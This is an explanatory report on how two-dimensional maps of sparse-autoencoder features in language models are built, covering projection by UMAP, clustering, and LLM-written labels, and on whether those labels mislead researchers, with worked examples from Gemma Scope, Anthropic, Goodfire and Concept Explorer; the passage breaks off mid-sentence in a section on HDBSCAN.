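# Two-dimensional maps of language-model features, and whether their cluster labels mislead users

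## What a feature map shows and how it is produced

A feature map of a language model is a scatter plot of what the model's internal activity appears to respond to. Each dot represents one feature, an entry in a large dictionary that a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has learned from that activity. Similar features are placed close together, colours mark groups of dots, and short phrases label both the dots and the groups. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) published such a map for 16,384 features of one of Google's open models in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They could see at once how many features concern programming and code, which they attributed to the model's training data.

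Researchers draw maps because there are too many features to read about one by one. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. A map lets a researcher see roughly what a dictionary contains, find the part that concerns her topic, and pick out features to examine or to steer (turn up or down while the model runs). She does this mostly by reading the features' names, most of which are written by language models. Whether the names mislead her depends a good deal on how they are produced.

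### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. This report uses Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, as its running example. Its residual stream, the list that every layer reads from and adds to, has 2,304 numbers per token, so the model's state at the word "dough" after layer 12 is a point in a 2,304-dimensional space. Researchers still use the model as a test bed, for instance in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026).

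A single neuron, one coordinate of a layer's activations, often responds to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Coordinates of the residual stream are even less likely to have individual meanings. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that one could apply a random linear transformation to this kind of representation, undo it in the weights that follow, and have an identical model. There is therefore no reason to expect its axes to be more meaningful than other directions, and they reserve the word "neuron" for layers where the architecture does single out the axes.

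The leading explanation for the mixed responses is superposition. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore give thousands of properties of text a direction each, provided that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network that had to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Directions this close together interfere. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so one property at full strength looks like its neighbour at about 31% strength, and the network has to filter that out. Rare properties seldom occur together,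 which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as the natural candidates for superposition.

Elhage and colleagues did not claim that large models work the same way, and superposition is probably not the only reason neurons have mixed meanings. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties, each requiring a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training can therefore favour a neuron with a mixed meaning even without superposition.

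### What the autoencoder does

An SAE tries to undo the mixing. From an activation vector x it computes a longer list z, and from z it computes a reconstruction x̂ of the original:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

In a common Gemma-2-2B SAE, x has 2,304 entries and z has 16,384, one per feature. The encoder matrix W_enc has a row of 2,304 weights for each feature. The feature's raw score is the dot product of that row with x, plus the feature's entry in b_enc. In Gemma Scope, the function f is a JumpReLU, which sets the score to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. The result is the feature's activation value on that token, and the feature fires if this value is above zero.

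The decoder matrix W_dec has a column of 2,304 numbers for each feature. This column is the feature's decoder vector, the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Lieberum and colleagues fix the length of every decoder vector at one, so the vectors can differ only in direction. The reconstruction is b_dec plus the sum of all 16,384 decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation value. Nearly all of those values are zero.

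The zeros come from the sparsity constraint, without which the exercise would be pointless. With seven times as many directions as dimensions, there are endless ways to write x as a sum, and most would tell nobody anything. Lieberum and colleagues train their SAEs to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, ‖z‖₀ counts the features that fire, and λ sets the price of each one. How sparse the result is depends on that price. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) lists SAEs of this width for layer 12 in which an average of 19, 38 or 68 features fire per token, at most about 0.4% of the dictionary. Sparsity costs accuracy: putting the reconstruction in place of the real activations raised the model's prediction loss by 0.45 with 19 active features and by 0.20 with 68.

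Lieberum and colleagues call the entries of z "latents" to distinguish them from whatever concepts the model itself may use. Here, "feature" always means one of these SAE entries. Whether the model contains a matching unit is a separate question, and Bricken and colleagues chose to stay agnostic about it.

### One feature, from text to named dot

Suppose that number 5,021 of the 16,384 features behaves as follows. (The feature and its values are invented, but the steps are the ones researchers use.)

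The first step is to measure how strongly each feature activates on a large body of text. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, computes activation values for the Gemma Scope features on 36,864 segments of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens (Li, Wen and colleagues, *ConceptViz*, 2025). One segment contains a recipe: "Cover the dough and let it rise for an hour." At "rise", the encoder takes the model's activations and outputs a value of 41 for feature 5,021. A few dozen other features fire on the same token. Feature 5,021 reaches 38 on "prove" in another recipe, 9 on "dry" in "let the paint dry overnight", and 7 on "cure" in a paragraph about concrete. It stays at zero on almost everything else.

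Sorting the segments by these values gives the top-activating examples, the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. For feature 5,021, they all come from bread recipes. A language model (GPT-4o-mini, in Neuronpedia's case) reads these examples, but not the passages about paint or concrete, and writes a feature label, a short description of what the feature responds to. The label for 5,021 is "bread baking".

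A projection method positions the 16,384 features on the map by converting each one's long vector into two coordinates. The usual method is UMAP, which is designed to keep each point near its nearest neighbours. Feature 5,021 lands beside features labelled "cake recipes" and "oven temperatures". A clustering method then assigns it and 140 other features to one group, called a cluster. A language model reads the labels of these features and writes a cluster label for the group, "Food and cooking". On the finished map, feature 5,021 is an orange dot in a region with that title, and its own label, "bread baking", appears when the user hovers over it.

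A better description of this feature would be "waiting for a material to set". Nothing on the map hints at it.

A label can fit a real feature well when the feature is strongly active and poorly when it is weakly active. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responds to Arabic script. When it fired strongly, 98% of the tokens were Arabic script, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. The mismatch does limited damage because strong activations also change the model's output more, but somebody who read only the top examples would not know about the weak activations.

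### Choices along the way

Somebody made a choice at nearly every step of this process, and other choices would have produced a different map.

- Which layer? Gemma Scope covers all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, at three places in each. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, compared features about food with features about electronic devices and found the two mixed together in early layers and much better separated in deep ones.
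- Which SAE? For layer 12 alone the widths run from 16,384 features to about a million, with several levels of sparsity at each. The successor collection for the newer Gemma 3 models, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe, offers a similar spread. Width affects how many dots a topic gets. In the work of Bricken and colleagues, base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) had one feature in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384.
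- What goes into the projection? *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the decoder vectors. Li and colleagues instead turn each feature label into 3,072 numbers with a text-embedding model and project those. A third possibility is co-activation, the tendency of two features to fire on the same tokens or passages. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of biological models of single cells, the decoder vectors were so close to perpendicular that UMAP returned a shapeless cloud, and the layout by co-activation replaced it.
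- Which projection method, and with what settings?
- How to cluster, and how finely? Li and colleagues cut the same set of features into 10, 30 and 90 clusters, and the user moves between them by zooming.
- Who writes the names? Hussein and colleagues had a language model write the cluster labels. Li and colleagues used a formula that picks out five characteristic words from the members' feature labels.

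When a map is made by projecting the labels, each dot's position depends on its label. If the label "bread baking" is wrong, the dot is also in the wrong place, and its neighbours will seem to confirm the mistake. On a map made from decoder vectors, the neighbours are at least evidence that is separate from the label.

### What a labelled map claims

A reader of a labelled map takes away three claims: features close together are alike, features of the same colour form a group, and the group's name describes what it is about. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true.

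Because the map has only two dimensions, distances on it can misrepresent how similar features are. Yan and colleagues warn that UMAP can separate similar features and group dissimilar ones. In their example, two features about music albums are nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP view distorts how close they are. Even if the labels there were good, a user who judged similarity by distance would be misled.

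The grouping can fail even when the positions are sound. A clustering method set to return 30 clusters will return 30, whether or not there are gaps between them. Features for bread and pastry may be similar and accurately named, but the line between a "baking" cluster and a "desserts" cluster may still be arbitrary. There is some reason to expect this, because Bricken and colleagues found that features merge as well as split as dictionaries grow, so the structure is more complicated than a tree.

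A feature's label can be inaccurate even when its position on the map makes sense. Li and colleagues describe a user who opened a feature labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics" and found that it also fires strongly on "plant" in the sense of a factory. The label was partly right, and the feature was sensibly placed among other environmental features. A second user, looking for features that fire on the names of superheroes, found one whose most strongly activating passages had nothing in common, so no short label would have been correct.

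Evidence for one claim therefore gives little support to the others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a feature's description as "a hypothesis about its behavior" and grades how well evidence supports it. A label based only on selected activating examples has weak support. Support is moderate if the label predicts when the feature does and does not fire on unseen text, and stronger if the label also holds up against hard counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. On that scale, "bread baking" has weak support, as does any label produced by the process above until someone tests it.

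### Wrong labels and misled users

A researcher can check whether the label "bread baking" is wrong by comparing it with what feature 5,021 does on new text. To find out whether the label misleads people, she has to watch them make decisions.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance on AI as accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes over-reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. This report uses "over-trust" to mean relying on a label more than its accuracy warrants, as measured by what users decide when the label is wrong.

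By this definition, neither saying on a questionnaire that one trusts a map nor accepting most of its labels is evidence of over-trust. If nine in ten labels are right, a user who accepts them all without checking will be right 90% of the time. Her answers will differ from those of a user who checks only when a label is wrong.

The effect of a label error depends on how much users trust the label. A bad label does little harm if everyone checks the examples before acting on it, but a mostly good label can do harm when someone relies on it in a case where it fails. For example, someone who suppresses feature 5,021 to stop a model from discussing baking could also spoil its advice on house paint.

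Critics sometimes treat evidence that a label is inaccurate as evidence that it misleads readers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported on the features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including one named after the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader worries that naming features after their strongest examples "gives a false sense of security", because most of the time that this feature is active the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Anyone with access to the feature could check the claim about the bridge by counting tokens, but the count would not establish that readers have a false sense of security.

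## How features are placed on a two-dimensional map

People who see two dots close together on a feature map will assume the two features are similar. How they are similar depends on the data used for the projection. Researchers have used three kinds: the features' decoder vectors, records of when the features fire, and text embeddings of the feature labels. Each kind produces a different map of the same SAE, and it can be hard to tell from the finished map which one the maker used.

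### Three inputs

On a map of decoder vectors, two features are close if they add nearly the same direction to the reconstructed activation. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. Cosine distance is one minus this value. The encoder determines which texts make a feature fire, so features with similar decoder vectors can fire on different texts. For example, the three base64 features in the 4,096-feature dictionary of Bricken and colleagues have similar decoder vectors, but one fires mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on base64 that encodes readable text. Their encoder vectors point further apart, which helps to keep each feature from firing on the others' tokens.

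They attribute the similarity between decoder vectors to similar effects on the model's output. After a letter or a digit of base64, the model should predict more base64, so the features push its predictions in almost the same direction. If so, a map of decoder vectors groups features partly by their effect on the output, and two features that seldom fire on the same token can be close neighbours. The evidence comes from a single-layer model, where the path from feature to output is short. In a deeper model, later layers transform whatever the feature adds, so similar decoder vectors are probably a weaker sign of similar effects.

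A co-activation map is based on comparing features' activation values over a large sample of text. Bricken and colleagues used one such comparison, masked cosine similarity, to trace how features split as dictionaries grow. They take the tokens on which the first of two features fires and compute the cosine similarity between the two features' activation values on those tokens. They repeat this for the tokens on which the second feature fires, and keep the larger result.

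Suppose a broad feature fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a narrow one fires at strength 1 on 10 of the same tokens. Their similarity is 10/(√100 × √10), or about 0.32, over the broad feature's tokens and 1 over the narrow feature's tokens, so the pair scores 1. A specialised feature therefore counts as very close to the general feature that covers it. An ordinary correlation over all the text would be roughly 0.32, which would place the two farther apart.

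How often two features coincide also depends on the unit of text. The base64 letter feature and the base64 digit feature should rarely activate on the same token, but they should nearly always activate in the same passage, because most base64 strings contain both letters and digits.

Features that fire together mostly have similar effects on the output, at least in the small model Bricken and colleagues studied, but this isn't guaranteed. When they matched features between two separately trained models, one pair had activations that correlated at 0.98, while their direct effects on the scores of possible next tokens correlated negatively. Much of that disagreement seems to be noise about tokens that neither model would have predicted. When they weighted each feature's effect by the token that came next, the results agreed well with co-activation.

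A map of label embeddings instead places two features close together if their labels have similar meanings. A text-embedding model converts each label into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Li and colleagues built their map this way. Once the labels are written, the layout makes no further use of the language model whose features they describe.

Feature 5,021, the invented feature that responds to materials setting but is labelled "bread baking", would plausibly have different neighbours on each map. On the map based on decoder vectors, it might sit near other features that lead the model to predict words about waiting and hardening. On the map based on co-activation, it would be near features for ovens and flour, because most of the passages on which it fires come from recipes. On the map based on label embeddings, it would be near other features with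 labels about baking, whatever those features respond to.

### From distances to a picture

All three inputs have too many dimensions to draw. The usual way to reduce them to two is UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive from difficult topology in *UMAP*, though the computation is much simpler. It first builds a network that links each feature to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the features as dots on a plane so that their positions would produce a similar network.

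The first step is to find each feature's k nearest neighbours in the original space. Anthropic's 2023 maps use k = 15. Each feature's part of the calculation leaves out all features except these neighbours, so with k = 15, it treats the sixteenth-nearest feature the same as the sixteen-thousandth.

Next, UMAP gives each neighbour a weight between 0 and 1. For a feature whose nearest neighbour is at distance ρ, the weight of a neighbour at distance d is

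w = exp(−(d − ρ)/σ)

The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, because its d − ρ is zero. The scale σ controls how fast the weights fall for more distant neighbours. UMAP sets a separate σ for each feature, by trial and error, so that the k weights sum to log₂ k.

If k = 3 and the neighbours are at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the weights must sum to log₂ 3, or about 1.585. The nearest neighbour's weight is 1, so the other two must sum to 0.585. A σ of about 0.151 gives them weights of 0.515 and 0.070. Doubling every distance doubles σ and leaves the weights unchanged. Adding 0.5 to every distance also leaves them unchanged, because ρ, which is subtracted from each distance, increases by 0.5 too.

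| Distances to the three neighbours | ρ | σ | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.151 | 1, 0.515, 0.070 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 1.2 (doubled) | 0.4 | 0.301 | 1, 0.515, 0.070 |
| 0.7, 0.8, 1.1 (each plus 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.151 | 1, 0.515, 0.070 |

If these are cosine distances, the feature in the first row has a close neighbor at an angle of 37 degrees, while the nearest neighbor of the feature in the last row is at 72 degrees and only weakly similar to it. UMAP assigns both the same weights, so it discards absolute distance before it lays out the map.

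McInnes and colleagues assume that the data lie evenly spread on a curved surface, and they attribute apparent differences in density to how distance is measured. UMAP therefore uses a separate distance scale for each point. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (2021), a tutorial and survey, explains that the scale is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones, which makes the neighbourhoods of different points behave alike. The assumption is convenient for drawing because no part of the data shrinks to a speck. Whether SAE features lie evenly on any surface is an open question, and a map's user has no particular reason to believe that they do.

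The rulers can disagree. A bread feature might give a pastry feature a weight of 0.515 while the pastry feature, which has closer relatives, gives the bread feature only 0.070. UMAP merges two such weights a and b into one by the rule

a + b − ab

which here gives 0.549. McInnes and colleagues suggest reading a and b as the probabilities that each of two links exists, in which case the formula is the probability that at least one of them does. It has a consequence for loners. If a is 1, the result is 1 whatever b may be. Every feature thus keeps a link of full strength to its nearest neighbour, even if the neighbour is a poor match and has dozens of better ones.

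The second half of the method moves dots around on the plane. It needs a rule that turns the distance between two dots into a link strength, to compare with the weight from the original space. The lecture notes *UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection)* write this rule as

q = 1/(1 + a·d^(2b))

where d is now the distance on the plane, and a and b are constants that set the shape of the curve (they have nothing to do with the a and b above). With both constants at 1, dots that are one unit apart have a link strength of 0.5, and dots three units apart have 0.1.

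UMAP then looks for the arrangement that minimises the total mismatch between the original weights p and the new strengths q, over all pairs of features:

C = Σ [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

This quantity is the cross-entropy. The first term is large when two linked features are far apart on the plane, and the second is large when two unlinked features are close together. In practice, the algorithm pulls linked features together, pushes each feature away from a random sample of others, and gradually weakens both forces until the positions settle.

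With the same curve, two features with p = 1 that end up three units apart add ln 10, or about 2.3, to the loss. Two features with p = 0 add the same amount if they end up a third of a unit apart. But an unlinked pair at three units adds only 0.105, and moving it out to ten units reduces the loss by less than 0.1. So once two unrelated groups are clear of each other, the loss barely constrains the distance between them. Readers of a finished map can reasonably ask which dots are close to a given dot, but they have much less reason to conclude that physics is more like chemistry than like cooking because the gap is narrower.

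The dots also settle in a local minimum, an arrangement that small moves cannot improve, and there are many of these. McInnes and colleagues start from a layout computed from the network, which makes the result more stable than a random start would, but two runs can still produce different maps of the same features.

### Two settings and two alternatives

The number of neighbours, k, sets the size of the neighbourhood that counts as local.

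*Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) lists the number of neighbours, k, among the settings that most influence the result. For example, the two dictionaries on Anthropic's 2023 map contain four base64 features in total, so each has only three others on the same topic. With k = 15, the weights of a feature's links to its neighbours must sum to log₂ 15, or about 3.9, and no single weight can exceed 1. At least 0.9 of each base64 feature's total must therefore go to features about something else, and those links pull the base64 features towards them. A smaller k would leave the base64 features more isolated, but it would also break large topics into fragments.

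The other setting, the minimum distance, fixes the constants a and b and so determines how close together linked dots can be. Lowering it turns loose groups of dots into dense clusters with clear space between them, even though the features are no more alike than before. The sharply separated clusters on a map may therefore result partly from this setting.

McInnes and colleagues divide projection methods into those that preserve distances across the whole data set and those that favour distances between nearby points. Principal component analysis (PCA) is in the first group. It finds the two perpendicular directions along which the points vary most and plots each point's coordinates on them. PCA preserves large distances fairly well if two directions capture most of the variation, but for SAE features they usually cannot. If decoder vectors pointed evenly in all directions of Gemma-2-2B's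 2,304-dimensional space, any two perpendicular directions would capture 2/2,304 of the variation, less than 0.1%. Real decoder vectors clump, so the true share is higher, though probably still small.

t-SNE, an older method than UMAP, favours local distances as UMAP does. It turns distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, with a similar search for a scale at each point, so it loses absolute distance too. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* credits UMAP with better preservation of global structure. McInnes and colleagues claimed only that it "arguably" preserves more, and given how little the loss constrains distant groups, their caution seems right.

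### Anthropic's and Goodfire's maps

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues published a map that places the 4,096 features of one dictionary and the 512 of a smaller one on the same plane. They made it from decoder vectors of 512 numbers each, using cosine distance, 15 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.05. A second map adds a dictionary of 16,384 features and lowers the minimum distance to 0.01. Putting several dictionaries on one plane was a good idea because it lets a reader see a coarse feature next to the finer ones that replace it in a larger dictionary.

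The features for base64 and for Arabic script formed tight clusters, as did many others. Bricken and colleagues took this as confirmation that similar features have small angles between their decoder vectors. This is fair evidence for the clusters they had already identified by other means. They knew the base64 features from the text on which they fire, and the decoder vectors independently grouped them. The evidence is weaker for the rest of the map, where a reader notices a cluster first and then looks for something its members have in common.

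In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported training three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 2% of the features in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. A dead feature has a decoder vector, so it could be placed on a map, but it has no activating examples to label.

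Scaling Monosemanticity includes an interactive UMAP and neighbourhoods, which are small maps of the features closest to a chosen one by cosine similarity. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further out, and tourist attractions such as the Isle of Skye are further still. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger SAEs also have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart nearby in the smallest.

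The other two neighbourhoods are less tidy. The one around an immunology feature had clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, as well as a cluster for legal and social immunity that was well apart from the rest. Legal immunity shares little with immunology except a word, so closeness in decoder space can evidently reflect vocabulary as well as subject. The neighbourhood of an "inner conflict" feature did not separate into clean clusters, although its parts had different themes.

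Templeton and colleagues concluded that distance between decoder vectors maps "roughly" onto how related the concepts are. Three hand-picked neighbourhoods support a claim of about that strength. Their one advantage over an ordinary map is that cosine similarity in the original space determined which features belonged to each neighbourhood. UMAP could therefore distort the arrangement of the dots but could not add features from outside the neighbourhood.

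Later in 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire applied the method to an open model. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* presents an interactive UMAP of features from an intermediate layer, found by an SAE trained on internet chat data. Users could pick a feature from the map and steer the model with it. The map had clusters for biomedical knowledge, physics, programming and name-related abstractions, and a large one for sounds and characters. Features for precise types of behaviour also clustered, but Goodfire noted that it had not yet verified that these features had distinct effects.

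On Goodfire's map, features for special formatting tokens and for text that recurs in every chat, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, lay in isolated points or small clusters away from the main mass. Special tokens often have very large activations, and Goodfire suggests that their features might also be large and therefore far from the others. It also suggests that the model and the SAE may have memorised the repeated passages, which would affect how they represent them. The first explanation works only if the map's distances take length into account, and cosine distance, which Anthropic used in 2023, ignores it. Isolated points do not necessarily represent exotic concepts, since some of these features respond to the most routine text in the data.

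Goodfire also removed about 3.5% of the features, including both harmful and dead ones, so an empty patch on the map does not prove that the model has no features there. In February 2026 it announced that it had deprecated the demo interface and the API that let outside programs use the features. Anyone who wants to test a label on that map by steering now needs another way to access the model.

### Concept Explorer, a map of labels

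Anthropic positions features on its maps using their decoder vectors. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) use the features' labels instead. They built their tool, Concept Explorer, because a single map with tens of thousands of dots is hard to read and browsing features one at a time gives no overview.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler demonstrate it on 36,864 features from layer 27 of SmolLM2, a small open language model. The research group EleutherAI trained the SAE on the model's MLPs (the blocks in each layer that process one token at a time). They ran about 1.7 million sentences through the model and kept the 16 contexts on which each feature fired most strongly. GPT5-mini read these contexts and wrote a short description of each feature. A text-embedding model then converted the descriptions into vectors, and the HUMAP method arranged them on the map.

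HUMAP builds a stack of maps, from a full one at the bottom to a sparse overview at the top. It starts with the neighbour weights of ordinary UMAP and uses them to run random walks between features. The probability of stepping from a feature to a given neighbour is that neighbour's weight divided by the sum of the weights. With the weights from the earlier example, the three probabilities would be 63%, 32% and 4%. After many walks, the most frequently visited features become landmarks, and only they appear on the next level up.

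HUMAP calculates the distance between two landmarks by comparing which lower-level features lie in their neighbourhoods. Landmarks whose neighbourhoods overlap heavily get a small distance, and those with no overlap get the maximum. UMAP then uses these distances to place the landmarks on the map. HUMAP uses further random walks to assign each landmark a region of influence, which is the group of features it represents on the level below. A user can select a landmark and project its group onto a new map, and so work down from a broad theme to single features.

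In one example, a landmark for markers and glyphs had 20 features in its region, and projecting them separated programming tokens, placeholder markers and list separators. In another, a dense area of punctuation features contained one that specialises in dashes and list markers. This helps users navigate the features, and the interface shows the activating contexts next to each label so that users can check what they find. However, the evidence that it works is a use case that Marcílio-Jr and Eler went through themselves.

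They also claim more for the map than its input supports. They describe HUMAP as a way to "visualize the activation latent structure", but the layout uses only embedded descriptions, not activations or decoder vectors. This affects two of the three questions the tool is meant to help users answer. One is which concepts are rarest, and they suggest looking for dots that are far from any dense group or have small regions of influence. On a map of labels, such a dot has an unusual description, but the feature itself may fire constantly. The other is how concepts overlap and influence each other. Similar wording is poor evidence of that, because two features can have nearly the same label and never fire together.

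Landmarks have a related problem because they are chosen using random walks, which pass most often through crowded areas. On this map, an area is crowded when GPT5-mini wrote many similar descriptions. If GPT5-mini uses a stock phrase whenever it finds no pattern, the features it could not describe could be placed close together and given a landmark.

### The angle brackets

The labelling prompt may have introduced double angle brackets into some labels. It encloses the token a feature fires on in these brackets to show GPT5-mini which token it is, so they appear in every context of every feature, whatever the feature responds to. An appendix lists the labels of 61 features, 21 of them in a group named "Markers". By a count of that table, 16 of those 21 labels describe double angle brackets as part of what the feature responds to, as do three of the 21 labels in the neighbouring group for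 programming, glyphs and emojis.

According to its label, feature 20480 fires on any word or symbol in double angle brackets, including word fragments such as "un" and "mid", the words "cold" and "Climate", a colon, and an arrow. Feature 16758 is labeled as responding to "the formatting cue" rather than to any particular meaning, and feature 2658 has nearly the same label. Most likely, GPT5-mini found nothing in common among the highlighted tokens and described the highlighting instead.

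Other labels in the group support the same conclusion, because their examples make sense only without the brackets. The label for feature 19336 describes a placeholder that obscures the full stops in web addresses. Without the brackets, the examples are ordinary web addresses, and the feature fired on the dot. "The dot in a domain name" would have been a sensible label. The label for feature 13962 describes editorial annotations, including one around the digits "22" in Avogadro's number, 6.022 × 10²³. Few authors would annotate those two digits, but a labelling prompt would have brackets around them if the feature had fired on them.

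This is an interpretation of the published table. Marcílio-Jr and Eler do not report any such error, and they present placeholder markers as one of the subgroups their tool reveals. They could be right about some of the features, because double angle brackets occur in real text, both in program code and as quotation marks in several languages. The label of feature 7941, which mentions chevrons around the names of languages on websites, might be accurate. The table also doesn't show how common the problem is among the other 36,803 features, because it lists groups chosen as illustrations.

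If the reading is right, though, the map made the error harder to notice. A feature for dots in web addresses and a feature for digits in scientific constants have no obvious connection, and they would probably be far apart on a map of decoder vectors. They are neighbours on this map because their labels share a phrase. A user who doubts one label and checks the nearby points finds more features that appear to respond to brackets, in a group that an analyst has already named "Markers". The user could take this agreement as confirmation of the label, even though all of it may come from one line in the prompt.

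Two simple checks would settle the matter. One is to search the original contexts for double angle brackets, before the prompt adds its own, to see whether any appear there. The other is to relabel the same features with the firing tokens in a separate list, instead of in brackets, to see whether the group still forms.

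## How clusters are formed and named

### From passages to a feature label

One extra line in the labelling prompt might have prevented the angle-bracket labels on Marcílio-Jr and Eler's map. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) also put double angle brackets around the tokens on which a feature fires, but they tell the labelling model not to mention the brackets.

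In a typical version of the first naming step, researchers run 10 million tokens of text through the model and pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which a feature fires. They mark the tokens on which it fires and list their activation values after each passage. The labelling model, Llama 3.1 70B, is told to write one short description of what the passages share, without listing alternatives. It is first shown a few solved examples. In one, the marked phrases include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

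The label therefore rests on 1,280 tokens. Paulo and colleagues expect to miss features whose pattern only shows over longer stretches of text. The instructions also allow the model to ignore uninformative examples, so the label may leave out passages that don't fit it. In an SAE for Gemma-2-9B with about 131,000 features, an average of 15% of features per layer did not fire once in the 10 million tokens, so they were not labeled.

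The choice of passages strongly affects the label. Suppose feature 5,021, the invented one that responds to materials setting, fires in 700 passages about bread and, always more weakly, in 300 about paint, concrete and glue. The 40 strongest passages are all about bread. A random sample of 40 would include about 12 of the others. So would a sample of four from each tenth of the activation range, since the weakest three tenths contain no bread. A model given 28 passages about bread and 12 about other materials might write "waiting for a material to set", or it might miss the connection and write "household instructions".

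Paulo and colleagues found some labels that were too narrow and others that were too vague. For one feature, the label based on the top examples described the concept of a buffer. The feature also fires on "buff" and "Buffy", which the label based on examples from the whole range covered. A judge who saw only this broader label picked out the right texts 93% of the time, against 74% with the narrow one. For another feature, the top examples led to a good label about food and leftovers, while examples from the whole range led to a vague one about prepositions, articles and words for quantity that was barely better than guessing.

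Sampling from the whole range of activations did better on average. But the test weighted weak and strong activations equally, which favours broad labels, and strong activations have more effect on what the model writes. I don't think either method is safe for labelling a map.

A prompt can also include passages that do not activate the feature. For its 2023 features, Anthropic showed Claude 2 up to 49 examples each: ten of the strongest activations, two from each of twelve lower activation intervals, five random passages, and ten in which the tokens that most activate the feature appear in other contexts. It also listed the next tokens that the feature makes most and least likely. Passages that contain "the" but cause little or no activation are evidence against a label such as "the word 'the'".

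A feature's label also depends on which model writes it. The page for Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, a labelling method adapted from OpenAI's, lists two labels for feature 19238 in layer 15 of the open model GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5-mini's label covers phrases with numeric percentages, especially in finance. GPT-5's label covers fixed-rate securities and problems about their yield and price. Both could be fair summaries of the same passages, but the first suggests that the feature responds to percentages and the second that it responds to bonds.

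### Merging and density

Eight invented features illustrate how clustering methods differ. Three concern baking: bread and pastry are 0.2 apart, and cake is 0.3 from both. Three concern contracts and are each 0.4 from one another. Two concern chess and are 0.35 apart. Each baking feature is 0.8 from each contract feature, and both chess features are 0.9 from the other six.

Hierarchical clustering usually starts with each feature on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. If the distance between two groups is the average distance between their members, bread and pastry merge at 0.2, cake joins them at 0.3, the chess features merge at 0.35 and the contract features at 0.4. Baking and contracts merge at 0.8, and chess joins at 0.9. These merges form a tree, and the map's maker chooses where to cut it. Every feature ends up in a group wherever the cut falls. A cut at 0.5 gives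 three sensible groups for baking, chess and contracts. A cut at 0.85 leaves chess on its own but puts baking and contracts in one group, which a language model must then give a single title.

HDBSCAN (Hierarchical Density-Based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise) also builds a tree, but it takes account of how crowded each feature's surroundings are. *Heterogeneous Graph Importance Scoring and Clustering with Automated LLM-based Interpretation* (2026) sets out the steps. Each feature first gets a core distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. HDBSCAN then replaces the distance d between features a and b with

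max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b))

With k = 2, the baking features have a core distance of 0.3 and the contract features 0.4. Each chess feature has one close neighbour, but the second-nearest one is 0.9 away, so its core distance is 0.9. The distance between the two chess features therefore rises from 0.35 to 0.9.

HDBSCAN links the features by these new distances and then breaks the longest links first. The chess features fall away at 0.9, each on its own. At 0.8, the remainder splits into baking and contracts. The baking group holds together down to 0.3 and the contract group down to 0.4. To decide which groups to keep, HDBSCAN gives each one a stability score, adding up over its members

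1/(distance at which the member leaves) − 1/(distance at which the group appeared)

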